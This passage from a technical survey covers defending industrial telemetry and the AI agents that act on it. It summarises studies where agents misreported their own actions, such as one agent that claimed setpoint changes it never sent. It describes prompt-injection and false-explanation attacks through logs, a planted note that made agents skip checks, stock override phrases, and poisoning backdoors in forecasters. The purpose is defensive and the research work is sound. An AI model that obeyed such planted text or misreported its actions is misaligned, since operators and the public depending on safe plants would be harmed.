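Removing outliers from the training data works against crude falsification but not against slow drift. In *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, Liang, He and Chen (2019) corrupted several kinds of electricity demand forecaster despite outlier detection. A stricter filter might stop more attacks, but it could also remove readings from heatwaves and burst pipes, which are the most important events to include in training.

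The operator can also keep a fixed reference set, such as a month of data that engineers have checked by hand, and test every new model on it. A model that had become worse at everything would fail, but one with a backdoor would pass unless the reference set contained the trigger. Sievers and colleagues tried a related defence, in which the server gave less weight to models that did badly on trusted data. It cut the increase in solar error caused by generated poisoning from 131% to 2%, but against the generated consumption backdoor, the error was slightly higher than with no defence.

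Reference data also goes out of date. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier work in which a test plant changed so much between two recordings that a detector trained on the first was useless on the second.

Comparing a new model with an older one can reveal slow drift if the older one is old enough. In the baseline example, one day of poisoning moves the baseline by 0.2 units and 30 days move it by 6. If the operator compares each baseline with the one from 30 days earlier and sets an alarm at 5 units, the alarm goes off after 25 days. But a genuine 17% rise in demand between spring and summer would also set it off. The comparison fails if the older model was already poisoned, and it reveals a backdoor only if the test data contains the trigger.

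In the Karlsruhe experiment, the most effective single defence was for each honest home to retrain the shared model on its own data, which removed the harm from both kinds of attack. Part of the improvement probably came from adjusting the model to each home, which tends to help even without an attack. The defence also requires clean local data, which a waterworks with a compromised meter does not have.

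### Tracing and removing contaminated data

After one of these checks raises an alarm, an engineer still has to work out which data to remove. A provenance record, which gives the origin and processing history of each piece of data, makes this possible.

Suppose a regional utility trains one demand model on a year of hourly data from the waterworks and 11 similar sites. In December the utility discovers that an intruder controlled the waterworks' gateway from 3 March to 20 April. The gateway supplied 1,176 hourly demand figures in those 49 days, about 1% of the training data. If each figure has a record of its source, the utility can remove the suspect 1% and keep the rest. Without that record, the training table contains only times and values, so the utility cannot tell which figures came from the waterworks and may have to discard seven weeks of data from all 12 sites.

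The record also has to cover processing, because one false point in the historian can change hours of interpolated values, which may end up in several training sets. The engineer can then follow the record forward from the gateway to find every average, dataset and model that used its readings.

After removing the data, the utility has to retrain the model. In the meantime, it can use the last version from before 3 March. For a running baseline, the utility would restore the value from 2 March and repeat the later updates without the false readings. In federated learning, the server would have to remove the hostile building's contributions and rerun every later round, because those rounds started from a contaminated average.

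All of this depends on someone discovering the intrusion and dating it correctly. If the intruder actually arrived in February, some of the poisoned data remains. An intruder who can edit the provenance record could also attribute false readings to another site, so the record needs protection too. Dahme proposes a Merkle tree, which condenses a whole dataset into one fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single label. But the fingerprint protects the data only from the moment someone computes it, and a reading that was already false by then will still match.

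## Language-model agents that act on telemetry

A forecasting model or a conventional controller accepts only numbers, so only false numbers can mislead it. An agent built on a language model also reads text. It may receive alarm messages, device names, error logs and technicians' notes along with the tank level, and outsiders may have written some of that text. If a customer mistypes a user name on the waterworks' website, the log will probably record what the customer typed along with the failed login. An agent investigating the website's errors will then read that entry and may treat it as evidence or advice.

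### A false number, a false explanation and an embedded instruction

Suppose the tank stands at 2.5 metres and an attacker wants the waterworks' agent to leave the pump off for too long. The attacker could try three things:

- A false number: the gateway reports a level of 350 centimetres instead of 250.
- A false explanation: the reading stays at 250, but a log entry claims that the level sensor has read a metre too low since its last calibration.
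- An embedded instruction: a log entry tells the agent to ignore its previous orders and stop the pump. This is the usual form of prompt injection.

An agent that believes the false explanation that the sensor reads a metre too low will add a metre to the reading and overestimate the supply by as much as if the reading were false. A test of the residuals will find nothing wrong, because every measurement is still true. The water balance cannot disprove the explanation either, because a sensor that always read a metre too low would still show the level rising at the right speed. A float switch at 3 metres could disprove it, since the switch would be on if the water stood at 3.5 metres.

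Some systems convert sensor readings into text before passing them to the model. *RIPA* (2026) describes a robot whose software condenses 360 distance readings into a short description of its surroundings and inserts it into the model's standing instructions. An attacker who falsifies the readings can therefore change the description in those instructions, but only to another description that the software can produce.

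### Misleading agents that manage computer systems

The most detailed measurements of this problem come from IT operations, where companies' use of AI agents is called "AIOps". When something goes wrong, an agent reads the logs and performance data, looks for the cause, and proposes or carries out a repair. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an outsider can choose the repair.

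The attacker can use only the system's public interface, such as a website. They send requests that fail, and the system logs the failures along with some of the text from the requests. In that text, the attacker gives a plausible cause for the errors and suggests a repair that would weaken the system's security.

Pasquini and colleagues tested this attack on a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service, all in a test environment. They used two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs: installing software from a malicious source, going back to a version with known flaws, and weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times. In about 90% of the 180 trials, the agent chose the attacker's repair.

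The attack had its lowest success rate, 82%, on the hotel service, because the telemetry there recorded only web addresses and garbled the attacker's text. The attack succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-4o and 84% against the newer GPT-4.1. Both models are old as of late 2026, so the 90% figure may overstate the danger to a current agent.

The researchers also replaced the false explanation with embedded instructions. They tried ten stock phrases, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, three times each in the setting that had been easiest to attack. All 30 attempts failed, and in just over half of them the agent identified the text as malicious.

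Among filters against prompt injection, Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard2 missed every false explanation, and a research system called DataSentinel missed 85%. This is probably because these filters look for text meant to take control of the model, whereas a false explanation answers the question the agent is already working on.

Pasquini and colleagues then built a defence, AIOpsShield, that relies on the regular structure of telemetry. Before deploying the agent, the defenders send a unique marker word through every input that outsiders can reach, then search the telemetry for it. An outsider could insert text wherever the marker appears. The software derives a template for each entry containing the marker, and from then on replaces the outsider's text with a neutral label before the agent reads it. A failed login at the waterworks might appear as "User#12 is not registered".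 The same name always gets the same label, so the agent can still notice that one user has failed to log in fifty times.

The researchers repeated the same attacks against this defence, without adapting them to get around it, and none worked. The defence barely affected performance. In 36 runs with ordinary faults and no attacker, the agent succeeded 18 times without the defence and 17 times with it. The defence can still fail if the marker search misses an input, if a log entry has no regular structure, or if the attacker can write to something else that the agent reads.

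### Agents that supervise physical processes

Only part of this applies to a plant. A Modbus register holds a small integer, so it can't carry a sentence, and a member of the public normally can't cause an error in the pump's controller. Plant agents get most of their text from other sources. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), for example, studies injection through industrial documents, including the sensor logs and technicians' notes that a model uses to write maintenance orders.

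Few experiments have put language-model agents in charge of a physical process and then falsified its sensor readings. The closest is *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026), which simulates a local power grid with 26 solar installations. An agent decides whether groups of installations may export more power, which could push the voltage above the limit of 105% of its nominal value. The attacker controls the installations' telemetry and falsifies it so that the estimated voltages are lower than the true ones, but the data still passes the usual tests for bad data. The agent can also read customers' smart meters, which the attacker cannot alter.

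A simple program that trusted the estimate approved every unsafe request. Three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) received 174 unsafe requests and caused no violations. Nobody had told them to check the estimate, but they read smart meters in 89% to 100% of all cases, then cut back the request, rejected it or referred it to a person. Their caution also meant that they released only 68% to 76% of the power they could safely have released.

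Xia then added a note, supposedly from the company that manages the solar installations, saying that verification was not required. Haiku approved 2 of 29 unsafe requests without reading any meters. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. These numbers are too small to rank the models, but they show that one sentence can lead an agent to skip a check that it makes by choice.

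Models without a second source did much worse in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026). In the experiment, a numerical program tracked German electricity demand and adjusted generation, and a language model explained each adjustment to the operator. The researchers added 600 megawatts to the demand reading for ten hours, which moved the program's estimate by up to 490 megawatts, about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. During that time, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini wrote 30 explanations, none of which mentioned anything suspicious.

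That result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the prompt told them to leave out the mathematics and showed them one hour at a time, and the program's normal error was already about 400 megawatts. A person with the same information might also have noticed nothing. Raval and colleagues also found that text in a data field attached to the readings could steer the explanations, but they did not report how often this happened.

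*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used language models as all five operators in a simulated nuclear control room. The attackers could only send messages, for example while posing as the plant's management or a supplier. The researchers replayed the same 149 attacks against four models, which lost a critical safety function in 8.7% to 12.1% of sessions, depending on the model. Fifty of the attacks succeeded against at least one model, but none succeeded against all four. The simulator is too abstract to show much about real reactors, so the results are mainly evidence that attackers can use messages to persuade a team of agents to take unsafe actions.

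### Typed fields instead of free text

A typed field accepts only one kind of value, such as a whole number from 0 to 400 for the tank level in centimetres, so it cannot hold an explanation or an instruction. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026) applies this idea to water treatment. The model receives figures such as predicted peak tank levels and the time left before a failure, and must answer in a fixed format that states how much to drain and for how long. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking the type and length of every field, and treating a command in a data field as a strong sign of attack. The best experimental support for this approach is still the AIOpsShield result, where removing outsiders' text stopped every attack.

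Typed fields can't catch a false number, because a false tank level of 350 is still a valid value. *RAG-Based Auto-Configuration for Industrial Fieldbus Devices* (2026) describes a system with the same limit, which reads manuals and proposes device settings. The system rejects values outside the safe range, so the main remaining risk is a plausible but wrong value inside it.

Removing free text may also discard more useful information in a plant than in a computer system. An AIOps agent rarely needs the text an outsider entered into a login box, but an agent that searches years of maintenance notes for earlier faults needs the technicians' own words as evidence. A plant could let one agent read the notes and advise people, while a separate agent that sends commands receives only typed values.

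### Cross-checks with an independent signal

Adding a second reading helps only if the agent, or the program that checks its decisions, uses it in the right way. Xia compared several automatic checks. The most effective one takes a smart-meter reading y from the part of the grid that the request would affect most, adds the predicted rise in voltage Δv, and approves only if

y + Δv ≤ 1.05

at every chosen meter. Suppose the false estimate puts the voltage at 1.02, the meter reads 1.04 and the request would add 0.02. The estimate leads to 1.04, which looks safe, but the meter leads to 1.06, which does not.

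A check based on the estimate approved 95% of unsafe requests during the attack. The meter check, combined with a small trial of the requested change, approved 3.1%. Asking the solar installations for their voltages again still led to 94% being approved, because the attacker sent the same false values. Xia also compared adding the meter readings to the estimate with checking them directly. When both methods were tuned to reject about the same share of safe requests, the improved estimate approved 32% of unsafe ones and the direct check 8%, because the false telemetry still affected the estimate.

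The direct check rejected 22% of safe requests, compared with 3% for the check based on the estimate. All of the test requests were within 1% of the voltage limit, though, and the direct check would rarely reject safe requests further from the limit.

An attacker who knew how the check worked could still distort the prediction. At first, the software calculated Δv partly from the installations' own reports of their output, and false reports let 87% of unsafe requests through. Calculating it from the operator's own commands reduced this to 20%. The waterworks would have a similar problem. A second gauge that bypasses the gateway would give the true water level, but the agent would still need a demand forecast to predict the level after the idle hours, and the attacker might have falsified that too.

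### Approval before action

The check can also be placed between the agent and the equipment to block any command that fails it. When Xia applied the meter check to the Claude models' decisions this way, no unsafe request got through under false telemetry, with or without the misleading note. In a later test, Haiku and Sonnet could call the same check as a tool and did so in at least 93% of cases. Making the check compulsory did not reduce violations. Nearly all the remaining violations were ones the check had missed, mostly because the grid's records listed equipment on the wrong phase.

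A second language model is a less dependable approver. *OperAItor* (2026) tested fault-handling agents in a simulated chemical plant with no attacker. With the small model Llama 3.2 3B, the plant stopped in 13 scenarios when nothing checked the agent's actions, in 7 when fixed rules checked them, and in 15 when a language model did. In one of Lee and colleagues' configurations, adding a safety adviser cut successful attacks on GPT-5.4 mini from 21% to 1%, but raised them on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33% to 43%. The adviser ran on the same model as the operators, and the Claude version approved many requests from attackers posing as someone in authority.

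A person's decision to approve a repair depends on the information they are shown. Pasquini and colleagues noticed that agents often made the attacker's explanation more convincing by adding true details, such as the exact version of the software in use. They did not test whether human engineers would approve the repairs.

An agent's report can also be false without any attacker. In *Narrow and Deep* (2026), an agent controlled real equipment that cools and dries air, and a safety layer refused 25 of its 61 commands. During one run, the agent sent no commands for more than three hours but reported five setpoint changes, four of them with readings that supposedly confirmed the change. An approver should therefore check the equipment's own records as well as the agent's account.

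*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that run computer networks and services. It finds fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, and much less for agents that change settings by themselves. The plant experiments are fewer and more recent, and all except *Narrow and Deep* were run in simulation.

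### Why a valid signature does not help

Suppose the waterworks' web server signs every log entry, and an outsider types the story about the miscalibrated level sensor into the user-name box. The server accurately records the failed login and signs the entry. The signature is valid because the server is genuine and nobody has changed the record. It proves that someone entered those words, but not that they are true. A hash-chained ledger such as the Agent Telemetry Protocol would also preserve the words exactly as entered.

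*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) describes the same problem in cloud services, where logs correctly record text that attackers choose, such as file names. The paper proposes separating the fields that the provider generates from those that users supply, then shortening the users' text and clearly marking it as data before a model reads it. The paper's prototype does not do this yet.

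Signing and sanitising can work together, but the software must check an entry's signature before sanitising it, because replacing the outsider's text with a label changes the entry and the signature no longer matches. The check excludes entries that an intruder forged or altered in transit. The software then removes the untrusted text and passes the rest to the agent.

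## How a hash-chained ledger exposes altered records

Each signature protects only one record. An insider at the waterworks who cannot forge the gateway's signature could still delete a signed reading from the historian, and the signatures on all the other readings would remain valid. A ledger links its records in a hash chain, in which each record contains a hash, or fingerprint, of the one before it, so nobody can change or remove a past entry without leaving a trace.

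### Three tank readings in a chain

The rule for the chain is

h(n) = H(h(n−1), reading n)

where H is a hash function and h(0) is a fixed starting value. To calculate each fingerprint, the gateway hashes the new reading together with the previous fingerprint.

Real ledgers mostly use SHA-256, whose fingerprints are 32 bytes long. This example uses a toy hash that multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the reading, and keeps the last three digits. If the starting value is 400 and the tank stands at 250 centimetres at noon, the first fingerprint is 650, because 31 × 400 + 250 = 12,650. Readings of 260 at one o'clock and 270 at two o'clock then give fingerprints of 410 and 980.

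Suppose the insider later changes the one o'clock reading to 290, and an auditor recalculates the chain from the stored readings.

| Time | Reading after the edit | Stored fingerprint | Recalculated fingerprint | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 250 | 650 | 650 | Yes |
| One o'clock | 290 (was 260) | 410 | 440 | No |
| Two o'clock | 270 | 980 | 910 | No |

The two o'clock fingerprint no longer matches, even though the insider did not change that reading, because each fingerprint depends on the previous one. Every later fingerprint would also fail to match. The first mismatch shows where the edit took place.

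The toy hash is easy to defeat. If the insider also changed the two o'clock reading to 340, the last fingerprint would be 980 again. With SHA-256, nobody knows a feasible way to find a value that restores the original fingerprint, so effectively no earlier record can be altered without changing the latest fingerprint, called the head of the chain.

### What the chain cannot do alone

An insider who controls the entire ledger can replace the stored 410 and 980 with 440 and 910, then recalculate the chain so that the altered ledger is consistent. Recalculating requires no secret, and an ordinary computer can do it for a day of readings in less than a second.

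Signatures prevent this forgery. If the gateway signs every fingerprint with its private key, the insider can calculate 440 but cannot produce a valid signature for it.

Sequence numbers help reveal readings that disappear before the gateway adds them to the chain. The chain exposes the removal of a reading from its middle, because the next fingerprint depends on that reading, but it remains consistent if the reading was never added. If the PLC numbers its readings, a jump from 41 to 43 shows that one is missing. The numbers have to be assigned close to the source and protected from alteration, or a dishonest gateway could renumber the readings.

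Neither measure stops a rollback, in which the insider cuts off the end of the ledger. If the insider removes the last hour of records, the shorter ledger still has valid signatures and no missing numbers. An anchor, which is a copy of the head kept where the insider cannot change it, exposes the cut. For example, if the regulator has recorded that the third fingerprint was 980, a ledger that ends at the second reading is missing at least one reading.

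Anchors also limit the damage from a stolen key. A thief with the gateway's private key can sign a new history, but the head of that history will not match the regulator's copy. If the waterworks anchors every hour on the hour, a thief who obtains the key at 15:40 can rewrite undetected only what the gateway recorded after 15:00.

The waterworks itself might also be dishonest. Because it holds the key, it could keep two ledgers and show one to the regulator and the other to the town council. Each ledger would pass every check, and the regulator and the council would discover the fraud only if they compared the latest hash in each ledger.

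### Proving a single reading

To prove that the noon reading belongs to a hash chain that ended at midnight, the waterworks has to hand over every later reading as well. With a Merkle tree, it can prove that a single reading belongs without handing over the later ones.

Suppose the ledger holds four readings with the hashes A, B, C and D. The gateway hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD. It then hashes AB and CD together to get the root, a single fingerprint for all four readings. To prove that the third reading is present, the waterworks supplies the reading and the hashes D and AB. The auditor hashes the reading to get C, hashes C and D together to get CD, and then hashes AB and CD together. If the result equals the root, the reading was in the tree.

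The proof takes two hashes for four readings and three for eight, because each doubling of the readings adds one level. A sensor that records once per second produces 86,400 readings a day. That is between 2¹⁶ (65,536) and 2¹⁷ (131,072), so a proof needs at most 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. The hashes of all the day's readings would take up about 2.8 megabytes.

Hash chaining is older than Bitcoin. Stuart Haber and W. Scott Stornetta proposed linked timestamps in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991) to stop a timestamping service from backdating a document for a favoured client. Each certificate included a hash of earlier ones, so the service could not later insert a document between two old ones.

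Certificate Transparency keeps public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and each log is structured as a Merkle tree. The log's operator can prove that a certificate is in the log, and also that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. An operator who had secretly removed an entry could not produce the second proof.

### A ledger for telemetry

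*Verifiable Telemetry Ledgers* (El Khatabi, 2026) applies these methods to sensor data. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the body that publishes internet standards, and is one independent author's proposal with no official endorsement. Such drafts expire after six months. Version 07, from June, expires on 6 December 2026, but version 11 replaced it in September and is valid until 10 March 2027. Several of the changes between the two versions closed gaps.

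The process starts with admission, the decision to accept a reading into the ledger. In the June version, *Verifiable Telemetry Ledgers for Resource-Constrained Environments* (2026), each device encrypts its message and includes a counter. The gateway checks that the message is authentic, that it has not already recorded the same counter from that device, and that the counter is not too far from the highest one so far. It would therefore reject a message replayed the next day. Version 11 leaves these checks to the plant, so a replayed reading that gets past the plant's own checks looks like a genuine repeat.

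The gateway then needs a canonical record, which encodes the reading as bytes in exactly one way. Otherwise, two programs might write the same level as 1 and 1.0 and produce different hashes, even though nobody had tampered with the data. The record has seven fields: a format version, the device's identifier, the counter, the time of receipt, the device's own time if it has one, the type of record, and the measured data. Once the gateway has accepted these bytes, it may not rewrite them, even into an equivalent form.

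In June the gateway collected each calendar day's records into one file, the daily artifact, so an attacker who changed the gateway's clock could move readings into the wrong day. In July El Khatabi replaced the days with numbered segments. In version 11, a segment normally closes after a set period, which the gateway measures with a timer that never runs backwards. If no readings arrive, the operator can choose to record an empty segment or nothing. Recording an empty segment is safer, because otherwise an auditor cannot tell whether the gateway was running.

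Each segment contains a Merkle root for its records and a link to the previous segment. In the June version, each daily file stored the previous day's root as its link, but that root covered only the readings, not the link to the day before. An insider who altered Monday's readings would have had to correct only one later link, the one in Tuesday's file, because Tuesday's root would have stayed the same and Wednesday's link would still have matched. Only the outside timestamps on the Monday and Tuesday files would have exposed the edit. In version 11, the link is a hash of the entire previous file, including that file's own link, so a change to one segment changes the links in all later ones.

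The June version also repeated the last hash whenever a level of the tree had an odd number of hashes. Three readings therefore had the same root as those three readings with the last one repeated. A reader could not distinguish the two cases from the root alone, although the daily file also listed the number of records and their hashes. Version 11 uses the tree design from Certificate Transparency, which does not have this problem.

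The gateway anchors each segment by sending its file's hash to an external timestamp authority, which adds the time and signs both. The authority never sees the readings. Its reply proves that the segment existed by that time, but not who created it, because version 11 does not require the gateway to sign anything. Operators who want to prove where their records came from have to add their own signatures. They also have to trust the authority, because anyone with its key could backdate a segment.

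If an attacker blocks the authority's replies, the auditor must report the result as incomplete. El Khatabi warns users not to treat an incomplete result as a success.

### What an auditor sees

El Khatabi gives the example of a customer who disputes a factory's shipment months later. The gateway has divided each segment into batches and stored a Merkle root for each, so the factory can disclose part of a segment without revealing all its telemetry. The auditor recalculates the roots of the disclosed batches, checks that all the batch roots together give the segment's root, and verifies the timestamp and the link to the previous segment. These checks do not verify the contents of the other batches or whether the readings were true.

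Partial disclosure works less well than the example suggests. The gateway sorts the records by hash before dividing them into batches, so that the root does not depend on the order of arrival. Because hashes are effectively random, sorting by them scatters neighbouring readings across the whole segment. If the waterworks makes one segment a day with 1,024 readings per batch, each segment has 85 batches. To prove a single reading, the waterworks must disclose the others in its batch, usually 1,023 readings from all hours of the day. Proving a disputed hour would almost certainly require disclosing the whole day, because that hour's readings would be spread across all 85 batches.

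Hourly segments would solve this problem but would require 24 timestamps a day. The 17-hash proof would also solve it, but El Khatabi leaves such proofs to a separate specification.

Withholding a reading does not always keep it secret. A tank level in whole centimetres has only 401 possible values. An outsider who sees the hash of a single record and can guess its other fields can find the level by trying all 401 values. Adding a long random number to each record would prevent this.

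### A ledger that AI agents read

El Khatabi's ledger mainly serves auditors who examine the records later. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a ledger called the Agent Telemetry Protocol, which is for AI agents that need to use the records within seconds.

Software beside the data source numbers the records and groups them into batches, usually of 256. It calculates a Merkle root for each batch, hashes that root with the batch's details and the previous batch's fingerprint, and signs the result. A collector checks each batch's signature, numbering and link to the previous batch, and rejects any batch that fails. The records then go into storage that He and Yu assume an attacker may control.

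The anchors are chain-head checkpoints. The collector regularly signs a note of the latest batch and its highest record number, then sends the note to separate storage. In the paper's overhead calculation, the collector does this once every 1,024 records.

A program also checks the ledger each time an agent requests data. It verifies the signatures and links for the requested period, compares the end of the ledger with the latest checkpoint, and labels the result as complete, truncated, tampered or containing a gap. The agent receives this label with the data, so it is warned of any detected problem before it acts.

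The label also makes an empty answer more useful. Suppose an agent at the waterworks checks for a low-level alarm last night and finds none. In an ordinary log, the alarm message might have been lost. If the ledger is complete, the agent can conclude that the trusted software recorded no such alarm, although one could have occurred without reaching that software. He and Yu tested this with 60 questions about faults in healthy services. Agents using ordinary logs wrongly blamed the healthy service 26.7% of the time, while agents using the ledger never did. When the researchers deliberately dropped network traffic in 30 further trials, the program reported a gap 28 times and a truncated ledger twice.

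### What the tests establish

He and Yu altered the stored ledger 500 times by flipping bits, removing records, creating gaps between batches and cutting off the end. The program detected every change. This is good evidence that they implemented the checks correctly, but the result was expected because the simulated attacker did not have the signing keys. The design relies on the signing software and the collector being honest, so it does not guarantee detection if an intruder has taken over the waterworks' gateway. It also cannot detect the removal of records newer than the latest checkpoint.

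The researchers also hid 50 malicious instructions in web headers and error messages, and gave the resulting telemetry to an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent followed 39 of them when it read plain text logs and 31 when it read a common structured format. It followed none in either version of the new protocol. A repeat with GPT-4o gave similar results.

The hashes and signatures did not cause this improvement. The protocol keeps free text out of the main record and stores it separately, with a hash that shows whether anyone has changed it. In 48 of the 50 trials for each version, the agent diagnosed the fault without opening the text. In the other two, it read the text with a label marking it as untrusted, but two trials per version are far too few to show that such labels work. The result mainly supports the case for typed fields, which AIOpsShield had already strengthened by other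 means.

All of these tests ran on two computing services, a hotel reservation system and an online shop, rather than in industrial plants. Both services ran on a cluster of 16 powerful servers, where signing a batch took 43 microseconds and checking it took 42. Checking 50,000 stored records added less than 1.2 milliseconds. An old PLC would be much slower, but a newer gateway in front of it could do the signing and checking.

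A plant would also need to reconsider the batch size. The hotel system handled 50,000 requests a second, so a batch of 256 would fill almost at once. At one reading per second, the waterworks would wait more than four minutes for a batch and 17 minutes for a checkpoint. It could instead sign every reading separately. If each reading needed the 136 bytes of cryptographic data that He and Yu give for a batch, this would add about 12 megabytes a day, which is easy to store.

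### Whether a shared ledger needs a blockchain

A blockchain is a ledger that several parties keep copies of, using a shared rule to agree on each new entry. The best reason to use one is that no party trusts another to keep the records.

For example, sensors in a tunnel under construction measure movement and vibration, and their readings could determine who pays if a nearby building cracks. CISSAN's *D4.4 Updated Network Logging System* (2025), from a European research project, describes a prototype for this situation. A security chip signs each reading at the sensor or at the logger that collects the data. The monitoring company then sends three copies through computers belonging to the tunnel's owner, the builder and the site supervisor. The receiving computer accepts a reading only if at least two copies arrive and match.

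The copies travel over the Lightning Network, a system for fast payments that writes only occasional results to the Bitcoin blockchain. CISSAN simulated several attacks:

- When someone removed the security chip, the first computer rejected the unsigned data.
- When an attacker altered the copy passing through the builder's computer, its signature failed, and the receiver accepted the other two copies.
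- When an attacker shut down two of the three computers, the receiver rejected the remaining copy even though its signature was valid.

In the second attack, the signature alone was enough to expose the altered copy, and the other two routes ensured that a good copy still arrived. In the third attack, the two-copy rule meant that losing two computers caused a complete loss of data. The rule also offers little protection against the monitoring company, because all three copies start from its computer. In CISSAN's example, the same company, Geodata, also runs the receiving end.

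CISSAN's link to Bitcoin is looser than the word "blockchain" implies. CISSAN plans to close two of the payment channels once a month and the third once a year, and treats each closure as an anchor. But an ordinary closing transaction records the two parties' final balances, not a fingerprint of their messages, so by itself it proves little about any particular reading. CISSAN separately writes the state of its cloud database to Bitcoin, which is closer to a real anchor.

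In CISSAN's second prototype, Eventchain, several computers check each new block of records and send signed votes, and a block needs 51% of the votes. A simple majority is safe only if no voter approves two versions of the same block. With three voters, a dishonest one could approve one version with the second voter and another with the third, giving both versions two votes. Classic protocols for this problem therefore require more than two thirds of the votes. A master node also counts Eventchain's votes, so the participants still depend partly on one computer.

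The alternative is a signed log with outside witnesses. The monitoring company would keep an ordinary hash-chained ledger, sign its head every few minutes, and send the head to the owner, the builder and the supervisor. Each would store only a few hundred bytes at a time. If the company later rewrote the ledger, any one of them could prove it by producing the old signed head. They would have to compare heads regularly to check that the company was showing them all the same ledger, but they would not have to agree on every new entry.

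Such a log adds little delay or data. He and Yu's collector took about 0.9 milliseconds to receive, check and store a batch, and the signatures and checkpoints added 0.67 bytes per record. At 100 million records a day and the cloud price they assume, storing the extra data would cost about one dollar a month. They did not run a blockchain on the same workload, so the two cannot be compared directly. But Bitcoin adds a block only about every ten minutes, which is too slow for a planner to wait for one before each decision. A private blockchain among a few firms could be much faster, but every firm would have to run and secure its own computer.

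El Khatabi's drafts moved away from blockchains over the summer. In the June draft, the default timestamp came from OpenTimestamps, a public service that anchors hashes in Bitcoin. The August draft required a conventional timestamp authority and made OpenTimestamps optional. By September, OpenTimestamps was no longer part of the basic design. Backdating an entry in Bitcoin would still be much harder than misusing one authority's key. A plant worried about key misuse can have two independent authorities timestamp the same hash, or occasionally anchor its signed log in Bitcoin.

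The signed log is the better choice for a plant with one operator, such as the waterworks. A blockchain mainly adds agreement on the order of entries, and a single sensor's readings already have an order. A shared ledger makes more sense where several firms write to the same record and each suspects the others would refuse to enter inconvenient data.

### Checking before a decision and auditing after it

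A cryptographic check can prevent harm or only help explain it, depending on when it takes place. Suppose the gateway signs a tank level of 250 centimetres and an intruder changes it to 350 on the way to the planner. If the planner checks the signature first, it rejects the false level. If nobody checks until a month-end audit, the planner leaves the pump off for too long and the tank may run dry. The auditor can then prove that someone altered the reading, which may matter to an insurer or a court, but it is too late to prevent any shortage.

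A ledger cannot protect every decision in time, because the PLC stops the pump without checking the ledger. But a planner that revises its schedule every hour has ample time for a check that takes milliseconds.

The newest readings have the weakest protection because no anchor covers them yet. An intruder could delete the last ten minutes of the ledger and leave the planner with an older, validly signed level. The planner can guard against this without waiting for the next anchor by rejecting any level more than a minute old.

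Even a slow check can keep altered data out of a model's training set. If engineers retrain the waterworks' demand model in December on the whole year's data, nearly all of it has had months to receive its timestamps. They can verify the data before training and exclude anything that fails. The insider who edited an old level in the historian would then fail to poison the model. This works only if the engineers compare the historian with the raw readings in the ledger, because the historian's interpolated values are unsigned.

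Checking readings before use also creates a new risk, because an intruder who cannot forge a reading can still corrupt genuine ones so that the planner rejects them all. The planner therefore needs a safe way to continue without new data. For example, if the last verified level was 2.5 metres and the town draws 8 litres a second, the tank falls by at most 40 centimetres an hour, even with the pump off. The planner then has at least five hours before the level reaches the 50-centimetre reserve, which is enough time to alert an operator or switch the pump on as a precaution.

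## Attesting the device that produced a reading

A ledger preserves whatever the gateway signs. If an intruder takes over the waterworks' gateway and makes it report a tank level of 350 centimetres instead of 250, the gateway signs the false level with its genuine key and the planner accepts it. To catch this, the planner needs evidence about the gateway as well as the reading. Attestation provides this evidence through a signed statement of a device's identity and software, which another party can check.

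### Three claims about one number

Suppose the outflow meter sends a signed reading of 8 litres a second. An engineer who calls this reading "authenticated" could mean three things, and each needs its own mechanism.

| Claim | What supports it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This message came from the holder of this key | A signature or message authentication code | An intruder may have copied the key or changed the meter's software |
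| This device runs this software | Remote attestation | The genuine software may receive a false signal |
| This value is what the sensor's circuit measured | Security hardware between the circuit and the rest of the device | Someone may have deceived the sensor physically |

A signature identifies the sender only while the key stays secret. A key in ordinary memory is easy to copy, so better devices keep it in a secure element, a tamper-resistant chip that signs data without releasing the key. But the chip signs whatever the meter's main processor gives it. An intruder who controls the processor can have the chip sign a reading of 6 instead of 8 without learning the key.

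The claim about the circuit is the hardest to support. *Toward Sensor Measurement Reliability in Blockchains* describes a "secure sensor" with a built-in security chip, and argues that the design stays safe even if an attacker fully controls the sensor's microcontroller. This works only if the readings reach the chip by a route the microcontroller cannot alter. The design also assumes a trustworthy manufacturer and a chip that stops working when someone tampers with it.

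Some instruments cannot sign their readings. The waterworks' level transducer outputs only a current, so the PLC is the first device that could sign the level. Anyone who tampers with the cable can change the value before it reaches the PLC.

### How a device gives evidence of its software

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, also known as RFC 9334, set out the usual terms for remote attestation. The document is informational and does not bind anyone, although it went through the main internet standards body. It defines three main roles:

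- The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself.
- The verifier compares this evidence with reference values, such as the fingerprints of approved software, and reports the result.
- The relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the device.

The evidence comes from a measured start-up, where a "measurement" is the hash of a program, not a reading of flow or level. A flow meter starts in stages. A small program in read-only memory hashes and then starts the bootloader, which loads everything else. The bootloader hashes the metering software before starting it. Because the device records each hash before the program runs, altered software cannot conceal the change.

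A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standardised security chip, can keep these hashes in registers that software can only extend, not set to a chosen value. To extend a register, the TPM hashes the old value together with the new measurement and stores the result.

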